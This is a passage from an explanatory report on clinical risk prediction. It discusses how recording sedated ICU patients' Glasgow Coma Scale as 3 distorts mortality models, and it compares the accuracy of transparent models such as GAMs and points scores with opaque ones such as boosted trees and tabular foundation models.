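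Scores from intensive care are harder to interpret. *The Predictive Validity of the Full Outline of UnResponsiveness Score* (Schey, Schoch and Kerr, 2024) reviewed 20 studies with 3,965 intensive care patients, about 46% of whom were intubated (had a breathing tube in the windpipe). Only four of the studies reported how many patients were sedated, and the share ranged from 16.5% to 91%. A deeply sedated patient does not open their eyes, speak or move, so they get the lowest score on all three parts of the scale. Their total is 3, the same as in the deepest coma, although they may be sedated only to help them tolerate a ventilator.

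According to van Schaik and colleagues, staff who cannot assess a sedated patient should enter "Unable to score due to medications", but guidance is unclear, and some enter 3 while others enter 15. Those who enter 3 are recording what they see, while those who enter 15 are presumably recording what they would expect to see if the patient woke up.

A breathing tube also causes a smaller error, because it prevents speech. An intubated patient who is wide awake and obeys commands scores 4 for eyes and 6 for movement, so if a nurse enters 1 for speech, the total is 11. A patient who is confused, opens their eyes only when spoken to, and pulls away from pain but does not obey commands also scores 11. Dong and Cremer (2011), in *Limitations of the use of the Glasgow Coma Scale*, note that the speech score is often unavailable in intensive care and that the total and the outcome may not be linearly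 related.

Even when no drugs or breathing tubes affect the score, patients with the same total can face different risks. Mateen, Horton and Playford (2022), in *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores*, cite several studies in which patients with the same total but different eye, speech and movement scores died at very different rates. They used the records of 321,203 injured patients in England and Wales to test whether the three parts measure a single quantity well enough to justify adding them. The scores fit that assumption poorly, even after they merged response categories that did not work as intended. They concluded that the total can at best separate mild, moderate and severe injury. Their test had to exclude everyone who scored 3 or 15, about 85% of the patients, so it provides no direct evidence about what a recorded 3 means.

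Wagner, Witry and colleagues (2026), in *Possible detrimental effects of postponed intubation during interhospital transfer*, used a German trauma registry to study 5,952 adults with serious head injuries who were transferred between hospitals. On arrival, 2,440 of them had a GCS of 3, and 2,377 of those (97.4%) were already intubated. Only 26 patients had a score of 4 and 21 had a score of 5. Head injuries alone are unlikely to produce thousands of patients at the bottom of the scale and almost none just above it. Some of the 2,377 must have been in a true coma, since guidelines call for intubating comatose patients before a transfer, but the registry figures do not show how many. Wagner and colleagues left patients with a score of 3 out of their main analysis because intubated patients are commonly sedated.

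### A curve that reverses, and what happens when it moves

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital enters its sedated patients as 3. Of all the patients with a recorded 3, 70% are sedated and have a mortality of 15%, while 30% are in a true coma and have a mortality of 50%. The mortality at a score of 3 is then

0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 50% = 25.5%.

Patients with a score of 5, hardly any of whom are sedated, have a mortality of 40%. In a GAM fitted to these records, the log-odds of death would rise from −1.07 at a score of 3 to −0.41 at a score of 5, and only then start to fall. The prediction of 25.5% for a score of 3 is perfectly calibrated for that group, although nobody in the group has a risk close to it.

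The curve can reverse with far fewer than 70% of the patients recorded as 3 being sedated. If s is the sedated share, mortality at 3 is 50% − 35% × s, which drops below 40% once s passes two sevenths, or about 29%. If s is 20%, mortality at 3 is 43%, so the curve slopes the way doctors expect, but the model still understates the risk of every comatose patient by seven percentage points.

Suppose a second hospital buys the model and treats 1,000 patients exactly like those with a recorded 3 at the first hospital. Of these, 700 are sedated and 300 comatose, and 255 die. But the second hospital's staff record sedated patients as 15, for which the model predicts a 3% risk of death. The model therefore predicts 21 deaths among the sedated patients and 76.5 among the comatose, but the actual numbers are 105 and 150. The hospital would appear to have 2.6 times as many deaths as expected, which might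 prompt an inquiry into its care, even though it differs from the first hospital only in how it records sedated patients' scores.

A model can also overestimate risk. If it was trained at a hospital where a 3 always means coma, it gives patients with that score a 50% risk of death. At the first hospital, it predicts 500 deaths among the 1,000 patients with a recorded 3, but 255 die. The hospital appears to prevent about half of the expected deaths, and a clinician who relied on the predictions would be alarmed about hundreds of patients who were only asleep.

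If the first hospital's records show whether each patient was sedated at the time of scoring, adding that as a predictor fixes the model there. The regression can then give unsedated patients with a score of 3 the correct 50% risk of death, and a sedation coefficient of −1.73 lowers the risk to 15% for sedated patients with the same score. The coefficient corrects for the hospital's habit of entering a 3 for sedated patients, so clinicians should not take it to mean that sedatives save lives. It would be badly wrong at a hospital that records the score from before sedation.

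A neural network can infer which patients are sedated from drug charts and ventilator settings, even without a sedation label. This may explain part of its accuracy advantage over a transparent model that receives only the GCS total.

### Published scores and curves

The reversal has appeared in a published risk score. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) built a program that searches for accurate whole-number points scores, and trained it on MIMIC-III. When they ran it without constraining the shape of each effect, it produced a ten-predictor score that gave patients with a GCS of 3 a lower predicted risk than patients with a GCS of 4 to 6. They noticed the reversal because they could read the points. They constrained their main 15-predictor score so that a higher GCS could not raise the predicted risk. In that score,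 a GCS of 3 to 6 adds 10 points, 7 or 8 adds 6, 9 to 12 adds 2 and anything higher adds none. This removes the reversal, but a sedated patient and a comatose patient who both have a recorded GCS of 3 still receive the same points for it.

Zhu and colleagues describe the reversal as a realistic reflection of the data that conflicts with medical knowledge. They attribute it partly to the training data containing fewer patients with a 3 than with a score from 3 to 6. Small numbers would make the estimate at 3 less certain, but they don't explain why it would be too low rather than too high. Sedation would explain this, although Zhu and colleagues do not mention it, and two details make it a likely cause. The program used each patient's lowest GCS in the first 24 hours, so someone who arrived alert and was sedated for a few hours could count as a 3. The ten predictors also left out mechanical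 ventilation, which would have roughly indicated who was sedated. Nobody has published the obvious test, which is to redraw the effect for patients who were not sedated.

Other models of intensive care deaths show no reversal. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a kind of GAM whose curves come from small neural networks. In the one trained on MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the same Boston records, predicted risk falls across the whole range as the GCS rises. *NODE-GAM* (2021) compares four additive models on MIMIC-II, and all four give comatose patients a higher risk than conscious ones. But it coded the GCS in five steps, from 1 for coma to 5 for conscious. If the lowest step combines scores of 3, 4 and 5, the models cannot show a reversal among them. *Neural Additive Models* may have used the same coarse coding, since it also used 17 predictors from MIMIC-II. These results show that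 a reversal is not inevitable, but a hospital cannot conclude from them that its own records are clean.

### Comparing units that record differently

Van Schaik and colleagues tested whether a model could be made less sensitive to these habits. They compared an older, traditional model, which they do not name, with a new GAM designed to withstand documentation bias. Both models were trained on the same records with the same predictors. To see how recording affected each model, the researchers sorted intensive care units by how often staff entered a GCS of 3, and separated the top 5% and the bottom 5% from the rest. They counted a predicted risk of death of at least 5% as positive. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of survivors a model flagged as positive, and the true positive rate is the share of deaths it flagged. Each cell lists the older model's result, then the GAM's.

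| How often the unit records a 3 | AUC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most often (top 5%) | 0.890, 0.930 | 0.356, 0.178 | 0.915, 0.890 |
| Middle 90% | 0.882, 0.923 | 0.277, 0.167 | 0.864, 0.855 |
| Least often (bottom 5%) | 0.852, 0.911 | 0.154, 0.098 | 0.687, 0.723 |

In the units that recorded a 3 most often, the older model flagged 35.6% of the survivors, which van Schaik and colleagues attribute to sedated patients whose records made them look comatose. The GAM halved that rate to 17.8%, but it also flagged slightly fewer of the patients who died, 89.0% against 91.5%. Whether the switch is beneficial depends on how many patients die. If 6% of the patients in such a unit die, close to the GAM's average predicted risk of 5.7%, switching to the GAM would avoid about 167 false alarms per 1,000 patients and miss one or two more deaths. At a 5% threshold,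 a false alarm counts as one nineteenth of a death caught, so the switch would increase net benefit by the equivalent of about seven true positives per 1,000 patients.

It is less clear how much of this improvement is related to recording. False positives fell by 50% in the units that recorded a 3 most often, 40% in the middle group, and 36% in the units that recorded it least. Most of the gain would apparently have come from a better model regardless of recording, and only the difference between the groups suggests that documentation mattered. The gap between units narrowed but did not close, with the lowest false positive rate at 0.43 times the highest under the older model and 0.55 times under the GAM. The units may also differ in their patients. A unit that specializes in head injuries or cardiac arrest will record many 3s because many of its patients are comatose, and the study did not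 separate those units from the ones that score sedated patients as 3.

A later paper, *Improving ICU Risk Predictive Models Through Automation* (2023), gives a fuller account of the company's work on the problem. It describes the Philips Critical Care Outcome Prediction Model, a set of GAMs with predictors designed to limit the influence of how staff record the GCS, the admission diagnosis and extreme vital signs. The study used 305,590 intensive care stays from 2017 and 2018 for development and 203,996 for validation. For deaths in intensive care, the Philips model had an AUC of 0.925, against 0.88 for APACHE IVa and IVb. For deaths at any time in hospital, the figures were 0.90 and 0.86. The Philips model was also better calibrated across different diagnoses and types of unit.

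The most relevant test used more than 120,000 patients from two health systems where GCS recording had changed abruptly. The researchers compared predictions from the year before the change with those from the year after, and the Philips model's predictions were steadier than APACHE IVa's. Steadiness alone proves little, because a model that ignored the GCS would be unaffected by any change in how it was recorded. That explanation is less worrying because the Philips model also had a higher AUC in the validation patients, so it evidently did not sacrifice accuracy for stability.

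Philips has a commercial interest in these results. Its telecritical care programme supplied the records, and three of the four people who made the 2021 comparison worked for the company, while the fourth worked for Microsoft. The 2023 paper concludes that its results support capturing GCS data automatically rather than through trained staff. No independent group has yet repeated the test of the two health systems.

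In both studies the transparent model was the more accurate one, but neither study included an opaque model. APACHE IV is a regression-based score from 2006, and a new model fitted to recent patients from the same network of hospitals should be more accurate. The results show that a GAM can improve on an older readable score while being less sensitive to recording habits. A large tree ensemble with the same carefully designed predictors might have done as well.

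### What to check before fitting a model

All of these checks use the records themselves, so a hospital should run them whichever kind of model it prefers. The simplest is to count the patients at each score. If many patients score 3 and very few score 4 or 5, as in the German registry, this suggests that many of the 3s are sedated patients. It doesn't prove it, because patients can cluster at the bottom of the scale even without sedation. In the English and Welsh registry, which used the earliest available scores, 11,072 patients had no movement response and only 1,579 had the next response up.

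The hospital should then plot mortality against the GCS separately for patients who were and were not sedated when scored. If the curve falls steadily among the unsedated patients but is flat or irregular among the sedated ones, the sedated patients are causing the problem. If sedation wasn't recorded, the hospital can use intubation instead, though it is less reliable because some intubated patients are awake and others are in a coma. Among the German patients with scores of 4 to 9, 20.4% of those who arrived intubated died, compared with 33.2% of those who did not. Chance or age could explain that difference, since only 54 patients arrived intubated and they were younger, but a gap of that size in a larger dataset would mean that the same score describes two different kinds of patient.

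Separate plots for each site and each year show whether the habit varies. Van Schaik and colleagues warn that units may change how they document the GCS without announcing or recording the change, so a model can start to go wrong on a particular date even though the patients have not changed. A monthly count of recorded 3s in each unit would catch this with little effort. Van Schaik and colleagues' comparison by type of unit needs only predictions and outcomes, so it is just as easy to run on an opaque model. They say they treated both of their models as black boxes for this comparison.

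As with treatment effects, the curve has to be flexible enough to show the fault. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that predicted mortality in MIMIC-II dropped sharply at a PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, of exactly 332. Someone had filled in missing values with that number, the average, and the drop probably appeared because the untested patients were breathing well. A GCS column with gaps filled with 15, or with the average, would hide the same mixture of recorded and filled-in values, so it is worth finding out how the database handles missing scores before plotting anything.

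How the hospital summarizes repeated scores also matters. The lowest score of the day reflects any period of sedation, however short. With an average, a patient who spends 24 hours sedated with a score of 3 and the next 24 awake with a score of 15 gets a 9, the same as someone moderately impaired throughout. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) used 48-hour averages, and its model had one risk curve for the GCS total and others for its separate parts. Because the total and the parts move together, the model could divide the effect among them in many ways, so a clinician could not judge any one curve alone. A hospital that wants to inspect the GCS effect should give the model the total or the parts, but not both.

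### Ways to code the score

The most direct remedy is to use the last score from before sedation. *Case mix, outcomes and comparison of risk prediction models* describes a national audit of intensive care in Britain that does this. Its units record a pre-sedation GCS for any patient sedated during the first 24 hours, and they also record the lowest ordinary score unless sedation lasted all 24 hours. A pre-sedation score reflects brain function without the effect of sedatives, but it goes out of date. If a patient bleeds into the brain on the second day under sedation, a score taken in the ambulance will not reflect it.

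Pre-sedation scores are also often missing, and the values researchers substitute can undo the benefit of using them. *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, a study of deaths from sepsis, used the score from before intubation where there was one and otherwise assumed normal brain function and assigned a 15. It describes this as established practice in retrospective studies. Sepsis often clouds consciousness, so the assumption is doubtful for these patients. In the invented example, assigning a 15 would give sedated patients a predicted risk of 3% when 15% of them die.

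Recording "untestable" as a separate category avoids guessing a patient's score. The data dictionary in *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome* (2023), a study of head injuries, gives no total when a patient is untestable. A separate field records whether the patient was sedated or paralysed by drugs at the time. Hegselmann and colleagues also kept unknown values in their own bin, so each risk curve shows the risk of patients without a measurement. With a separate category, the model estimates the average risk of untestable patients directly. That average depends on whom the hospital sedates and whether its staff use the category consistently, so it may not hold at other hospitals.

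Another option is to use only the movement score, which assessors can record even when a breathing tube prevents the patient from speaking. *Those who speak survive*, a study of trauma patients, cites several earlier studies in which the movement score predicted survival about as well as the total did. It also notes that assessors find movement the hardest part to score. Sedation remains a problem, because sedatives suppress movement too and paralysing drugs abolish it.

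Some specialists would replace the GCS with the FOUR score, which drops speech and adds brainstem reflexes and breathing pattern, which staff can assess in most intubated patients. Schey and colleagues found seven studies that used both scales within a day of admission to predict death in hospital. The FOUR score had a higher AUC in six of them, usually by a few hundredths, and the same AUC in the seventh. However, nine of the 20 studies in the review excluded sedated patients, and the reviewers rated every study at moderate or high risk of bias, so the advantage may not extend to patients whose GCS is hard to record. A hospital also cannot train a model on FOUR scores if its staff have not recorded them.

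Clinicians should not rely heavily on any version of the GCS by itself. Schey and colleagues note that its originators advise against using the total alone to judge a patient's prospects. In *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, Muehlschlegel, Rajajee and colleagues (2024) assessed ten clinical findings for counselling families, including the GCS and its movement score on admission. They rated only the failure of both pupils to react to light as even moderately reliable, and only if drugs or injuries had not interfered with the examination. Their standard is strict because families may decide to end life support based on what they are told. They accept that a finding too unreliable to use alone can still contribute to a sound model.

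When the charted score is missing or suspect, researchers can try to recover it from doctors' and nurses' notes. Fernandes, Turley and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records*, trained a regression model on the daily notes of patients in Boston hospitals and in MIMIC-III. They removed the names of sedatives and anaesthetics from the text so the model would rely on descriptions of consciousness. The model sorted days into severe (3 to 8), moderate (9 to 12) and mild (13 to 15) impairment with an AUC of 0.96. A version trained at one hospital group and tested on MIMIC-III had an AUC of 0.90.

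These results are less useful for checking how scores were recorded than they appear. The model learned to reproduce the charted scores, so wherever a nurse had entered a 3 for a sedated patient, 3 counted as the correct answer. Deleting the sedatives from the notes does not change that answer, and it removes the words that would have revealed the error. Mentions of critical interventions were among the terms that pushed predictions toward severe impairment, as one would expect if many of the charted 3s belonged to patients on ventilators. The severe group also combines all scores from 3 to 8, and a second version that predicted the exact score was typically off by about 2.3 points, so neither version can separate a 3 from a 5.

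If a hospital only needs to know how many of its recorded 3s came from sedated patients, reading the notes by hand may be enough. Two clinicians could review 100 randomly chosen charts in a few days. If 70 of those patients had been sedated, the true share would probably lie between about 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to show that the hospital cannot use the score of 3 unchanged in a model.

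## Measuring the accuracy a transparent model gives up

Once a hospital has decided what to predict and checked its records, it can fit both kinds of model and compare their scores. In published comparisons, the opaque model's AUC is higher than the transparent model's by anywhere from zero to about 0.14. The difference depends partly on the kind of data and partly on how good a transparent model the researchers built.

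### What a difference of 0.01 means

Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A model with an AUC of 0.85 ranks 76,500 of these pairs correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.86 ranks 77,400 correctly. Dividing the extra 900 pairs by the 100 deaths shows that the second model ranks each patient who died at higher risk than nine more of the 900 survivors, on average. For an AUC difference of 0.02, the average is 18 more survivors.

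If a ward can review its 100 highest-risk patients, moving someone up nine places in the risk ranking matters if they go from 109th to 100th, but not if they go from 600th to 591st. Net benefit accounts for this because it depends only on which patients a model flags. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, clinicians act at a predicted risk of 10%, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. The transparent model flags 270 patients, 70 of whom die, and the opaque model flags 261, of whom 71 die. Their net benefits are 0.070 − 0.200/9 = 0.048 and 0.071 − 0.190/9 = 0.050. The difference is equivalent to about two more true positives per 1,000 patients, with no more false positives.

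Chance can easily produce an AUC gap of 0.01. With 100 deaths and 900 survivors, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.85 runs from about 0.80 to 0.90. When two models are tested on the same patients, chance affects both AUCs in much the same way, so the comparison should use the confidence interval for the difference between them. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.9 from sample to sample, that interval still extends about 0.02 on either side of the estimated difference. Detecting a gap of 0.01 with any confidence takes around 1,000 deaths.

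### Setting up a fair comparison

Both models should get the same patients and the same predictors, because extra information can improve accuracy far more than a different kind of model does. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) fitted ten kinds of model to survey answers from 442,067 US adults to identify those who had had a heart attack. With all 39 predictors, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. They then removed an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest CT scan, two predictors that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease. Every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and the ten AUCs were within 0.0045 of one another. If only one model had kept those two predictors, its apparent advantage would have been more than ten times the largest real difference between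 the models.

The transparent model used for comparison also has to be a good one. *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning* uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, to predict brain haemorrhage after doctors reopen a blocked artery in the brain. In an external test cohort, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.955, a newly fitted logistic regression had 0.949, and three published risk models had between 0.66 and 0.76. Comparing TabPFN with only the published models would have overstated how much accuracy a transparent model gives up.

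Tuning can shift a model's AUC by as much as the gap between the transparent and opaque models being compared. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), one boosted-tree program reached an AUC of 0.849, while another reached 0.827 after light tuning and 0.839 after more. Logistic regression and a random forest scored between 0.809 and 0.821. If a hospital tunes its opaque model for a month and runs the transparent one on default settings, part of the gap it measures will be due to the difference in tuning.

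The test patients should come from a later period or another hospital. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports an AUC of 0.964 on held-out patients, 0.925 on later patients and 0.858 at a different hospital (confidence interval 0.763 to 0.943). Drops of that size would outweigh a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 measured where the models were developed. A transparent model's AUC can fall as much, so the hospital has to test both models.

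Calibration should also be compared between models trained with the same settings. Many programs can give extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, which inflates every predicted probability of that outcome. Bin Tareaf and colleagues weighted their conventional models this way, and the predicted and observed rates then differed by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. The pretrained networks, which they ran without weighting, were off by only 1 point. When they refitted the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a transparent model, without weights, its error fell to 0.3 points, so its poor calibration had come from the weighting rather than the type of model.

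Finally, the hospital should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the limit at 0.005 AUC. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, required the transparent model to keep 90% of the opaque model's AUC above the chance level of 0.5. Under that rule, an AUC of 0.65 may fall to 0.635, and an AUC of 0.90 may fall to 0.86. The second loss means four fewer correctly ranked pairs of patients in every 100, which many hospitals would want to avoid.

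### Where the gap is small

*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from intensive care. The study used the first 24 hours of records for 35,128 MIMIC-III patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than three days and a stay of more than seven. XGBoost, the best opaque model, beat the best transparent one, an EBM, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of AUC. This means that, given pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, XGBoost ranked at most nine more pairs correctly per 1,000. Its advantage in precision-recall area was larger, at 1.0 to 2.8 points. For predicting death, the EBM had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.863 for a random forest and 0.853 for logistic regression.

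Those models had 465 predictors because the researchers summarized each measurement in 42 ways, and 465 curves are too many for a clinician to read. Cutting the list to 14 lowered the AUC for deaths by 1.4 to 2.7 points in both additive and opaque models. With these short lists, the EBM's AUC was still within 1.0 point of XGBoost's. The choice of predictors therefore affected accuracy more than the choice between a transparent and an opaque model. However, all the patients came from one Boston hospital, and the researchers tested the models on random fifths of them rather than on later admissions.

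In their readmission study, Caruana and colleagues trained models on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on 100,823 later patients, from 2013. About 9% of the 2013 patients were readmitted within 30 days.

| Model | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.7671 |
| GAM | 0.7795 |
| GAM with two-predictor terms | 0.7833 |
| Boosted trees | 0.7835 |

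The fuller GAM and the boosted trees differ by two pairs in 10,000. Logistic regression trails them by three pairs in 100, so a hospital that considered it the only transparent candidate would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy transparency requires giving up. Replacing its straight lines with curves recovers nearly nine tenths of that loss. Cutting measurements into bands can lose some of that gain. On the pneumonia data, bands chosen by doctors lowered the GAM's accuracy by about one pair in 100. The fuller GAM needed 4,456 terms to match the boosted trees on readmission, so a hospital cannot infer from that result how well a model short enough to read through would score.

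In the heart attack survey, with the two suspect predictors removed, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best opaque model, a pretrained network called TabICL, had 0.8440. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people from the next year's survey, the AUCs changed by less than 0.002. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. The models identified heart attacks that people already knew about, which is easier than predicting future ones, and even plain logistic regression reached 0.8405.

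Pigot and colleagues took on a harder problem, predicting death within a year of a heart transplant, using data from 50,356 recipients. They trained on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and tested on those from 2020 to 2022, after a change in US allocation rules had brought in much sicker patients. Their method averages an opaque model's output over the other predictors to draw a curve for each predictor and each pair of predictors. They then use a regression on the actual deaths to select and weight the curves. The result is a nomogram, a chart on which a clinician adds up points.

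The nomograms made from the five source models all met the 90% rule and generally kept those models' calibration and net benefit. Those made from neural networks, random forests and boosted trees were not detectably better or worse at ranking patients than a GAM and an EBM fitted directly to the data. None of the models predicted these deaths well, and an opaque model has less accuracy to gain when the outcome is hard to predict from the data.

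### GroupFasterRisk

Zhu and colleagues built GroupFasterRisk to close the accuracy gap between transparent and more accurate models, using a points score that fits on one page. Finding the best whole-number score is computationally intractable for problems of this size, so the program searches for very good ones in stages.

1. It turns each measurement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is 45 or younger, and adds a question for whether the value is missing.
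2. It fits a logistic regression to these questions under limits set by the user. These cap the number of predictors, the number of non-zero coefficients and the size of each coefficient. The user can also require risk to move in only one direction as a measurement rises. At each step of this search, the program carries forward several partial models instead of only the best one.
3. Starting from that solution, it collects a varied pool of other models that obey the same limits and fit almost as well.
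4. For the best models in the pool, it tries different multipliers, scales the coefficients up and rounds them to whole numbers in a way that keeps the loss of fit small.

The predicted risk is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points + w₀) / m))

where w₀ is a starting value and m is the multiplier. A larger m makes each point worth less, so rounding does less damage. In the main 15-predictor score, 50 points mean a 12.7% risk of death and 67 points mean 50%, which puts m at about 9. The user receives a set of finished scorecards and can pick the one that makes most clinical sense.

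Zhu and colleagues trained the scores on 30,238 patients in MIMIC-III and tested them in the many hospitals of eICU.

| Score | Predictors | AUC, MIMIC-III | AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not available | 0.873 |

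OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are established severity scores, so these results show that a better search improves on older transparent models. APACHE IVa leads by 0.009 on eICU, but it predicted about a quarter more deaths than occurred there, while the 40-predictor score predicted about 3% too few. On MIMIC-III, going from 40 predictors to 10 lowered performance by 0.045, several times the gap that Bohlen and colleagues found between an EBM and XGBoost. A hospital that insists on a ten-line scorecard therefore loses accuracy mostly because the scorecard is so short.

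Zhu and colleagues also compared their scores with opaque models that used the same 49 candidate predictors. A random forest had the highest AUC and area under the precision-recall curve, but it needed about a million parameters, while the GroupFasterRisk scores used at most 82. Zhu and colleagues call their scores "on par" with opaque models, which is fair because the gap is small, though it is not zero.

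### Pretrained models for tables

Until recently, boosted trees were generally the most accurate models for tables of hospital data. They now compete with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. These newer models take the records and outcomes of a hospital's past patients as input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and predict outcomes for new patients without further training. They are opaque because each prediction depends on millions of weights and on all the past patient records supplied.

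In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN and nine other models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* compared TabPFN with logistic regression on the same ten predictors in a small group of patients. The table lists these results alongside those of the two studies already described.

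| Data | Transparent model | Best opaque model | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, past heart attack | EBM, 0.843 | TabICL, 0.844 | 0.001 |
| Wu and colleagues, dataset 2 | logistic regression, 0.785 | CatBoost, 0.786 | 0.001 |
| *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*, brain haemorrhage | logistic regression, 0.949 | TabPFN, 0.955 | 0.006 |
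| Wu and colleagues, dataset 5 | logistic regression, 0.887 | TabPFN, 0.901 | 0.014 |
| Wu and colleagues, dataset 1 | logistic regression, 0.831 | TabPFN, 0.887 | 0.056 |
| *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* | logistic regression, 0.728 | TabPFN, 0.822 | 0.094 |

The Parkinson's result is uncertain because the AUCs varied by 0.05 to 0.09 from one part of the data to another. The gap of 0.056 in dataset 1 is more reliable, since a random forest and two boosted-tree programs also reached at least 0.88 there. Those patients' data contain a pattern that a linear model misses. It may consist of curved relationships between single findings and the outcome, which a GAM would capture, or of interactions among several findings, which it would not. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the Parkinson's study fitted a GAM, so the larger gaps in the table measure only the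 accuracy lost by using logistic regression. Opaque models can also perform badly. TabNet, a neural network for tables, had an AUC of 0.350 on dataset 1, which is worse than guessing.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with an EBM on small tabular datasets from many fields. On the datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, TabPFN had an average rank of 1.6 among six models, the EBM 2.3 and XGBoost 3.3. The EBM had an advantage because the researchers had used TabPFN to find which combinations of predictors were worth adding to it. Ranks don't show how large the gaps were, but the order suggests that an EBM that matches boosted trees may still be less accurate than the newest neural networks.

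Much of that lead may not require a deep network. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the layers in each of eight tabular foundation models with a single linear step. The median loss in AUC across 171 datasets was at most 0.002. On MIMIC-III, TabPFN-3 lost 0.009 in AUC when only one of its main processing blocks was left. That block still mixes every predictor with every other, so the smaller model takes less compute to run but is no easier to interpret.

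### Where the gap is larger

One of the widest published gaps concerns a dangerous change in heart rhythm that some drugs cause, visible on an electrocardiogram as a prolonged QT interval. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation*, Simon, Trinkley and colleagues (2022) studied 35,639 inpatients who had taken at least one of 39 suspect drugs. On the test patients, a six-layer neural network had an AUC of 0.776 and the transparent model 0.636. This means that in about 14 more of every 100 pairs of patients, one with a prolonged QT interval and one without, the network gave the higher risk to the patient who had it.

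The comparison favored the network, which used more than 10,000 diagnoses and drugs as inputs. The transparent model sorted patients into four broad groups by diagnosis, then predicted risk from the group and the number of high-risk drugs. A patient with kidney failure and one with sepsis could fall into the same group and get the same prediction. An additive model using even 50 of the diagnoses would have been a fairer comparison, but nobody knows how much of the gap it would have closed. Some of the network's accuracy may also have come from doctors' own suspicions. Potassium and magnesium were among the drugs most strongly linked to the outcome, and Simon and colleagues think doctors were probably giving them to treat or prevent it. The network also overestimated risk until the researchers recalibrated it.

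The case for opaque models is stronger when they predict from long medical histories. A health-record foundation model is a neural network pretrained on the sequence of diagnoses, drugs and tests in many patients' records. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results for one of them, CLMBR, on the public benchmark EHRSHOT. For three outcomes (a long hospital stay, readmission and admission to intensive care), CLMBR's average AUC was 0.824, against 0.774 for boosted trees and 0.719 for logistic regression. For readmission alone, its AUC was 0.059 higher than logistic regression's. Logistic regression did better on new diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.749 against CLMBR's 0.707, mostly because CLMBR did little better than chance on coeliac disease.

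The foundation model's advantage seems to be large for cancer. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.933 for breast cancer and 0.931 for liver cancer with its largest model, against 0.899 and 0.743 for LightGBM. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of healthy people, the foundation model detected 37.6% of the breast cancers and the boosted trees about 20%. Some of the other gaps look inflated. For lung cancer, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.705 and LightGBM 0.873, although the two programs build much the same kind of model, so at least one was probably badly tuned. The foundation model's AUC of 0.914 is about 0.21 higher than XGBoost's but only 0.04 higher than LightGBM's.

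In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), a foundation model called MOTOR was better at predicting several cancers three years ahead than XGBoost was one year ahead. Few doctors would have suspected the cancer three years before diagnosis, so MOTOR's predictions are less likely to reflect their suspicions.

None of these studies of long records tested an additive model, which would have been at a disadvantage because it cannot take a sequence as input. Someone has to choose which summaries of the history to give it. Good summaries help a great deal. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, for example, the strongest terms were counts of hospital visits in the past 3, 6 and 12 months. But a pretrained network can also use patterns of timing and order that nobody thought to include.

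Images are harder still, because the same pixel may fall on a rib in one chest X-ray and on the lung in the next, which makes a risk curve for its brightness meaningless. Before a transparent model can use an image, someone has to turn it into findings, such as the yes-or-no predictors for lung collapse and fluid around the lung in the pneumonia records, and any information that person doesn't write down is lost. Free text lies somewhere in between. The regression that Fernandes and colleagues trained on hospital notes uses individual terms, which a reader can inspect, but the notes largely described the condition it was predicting.

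### Rudin's argument

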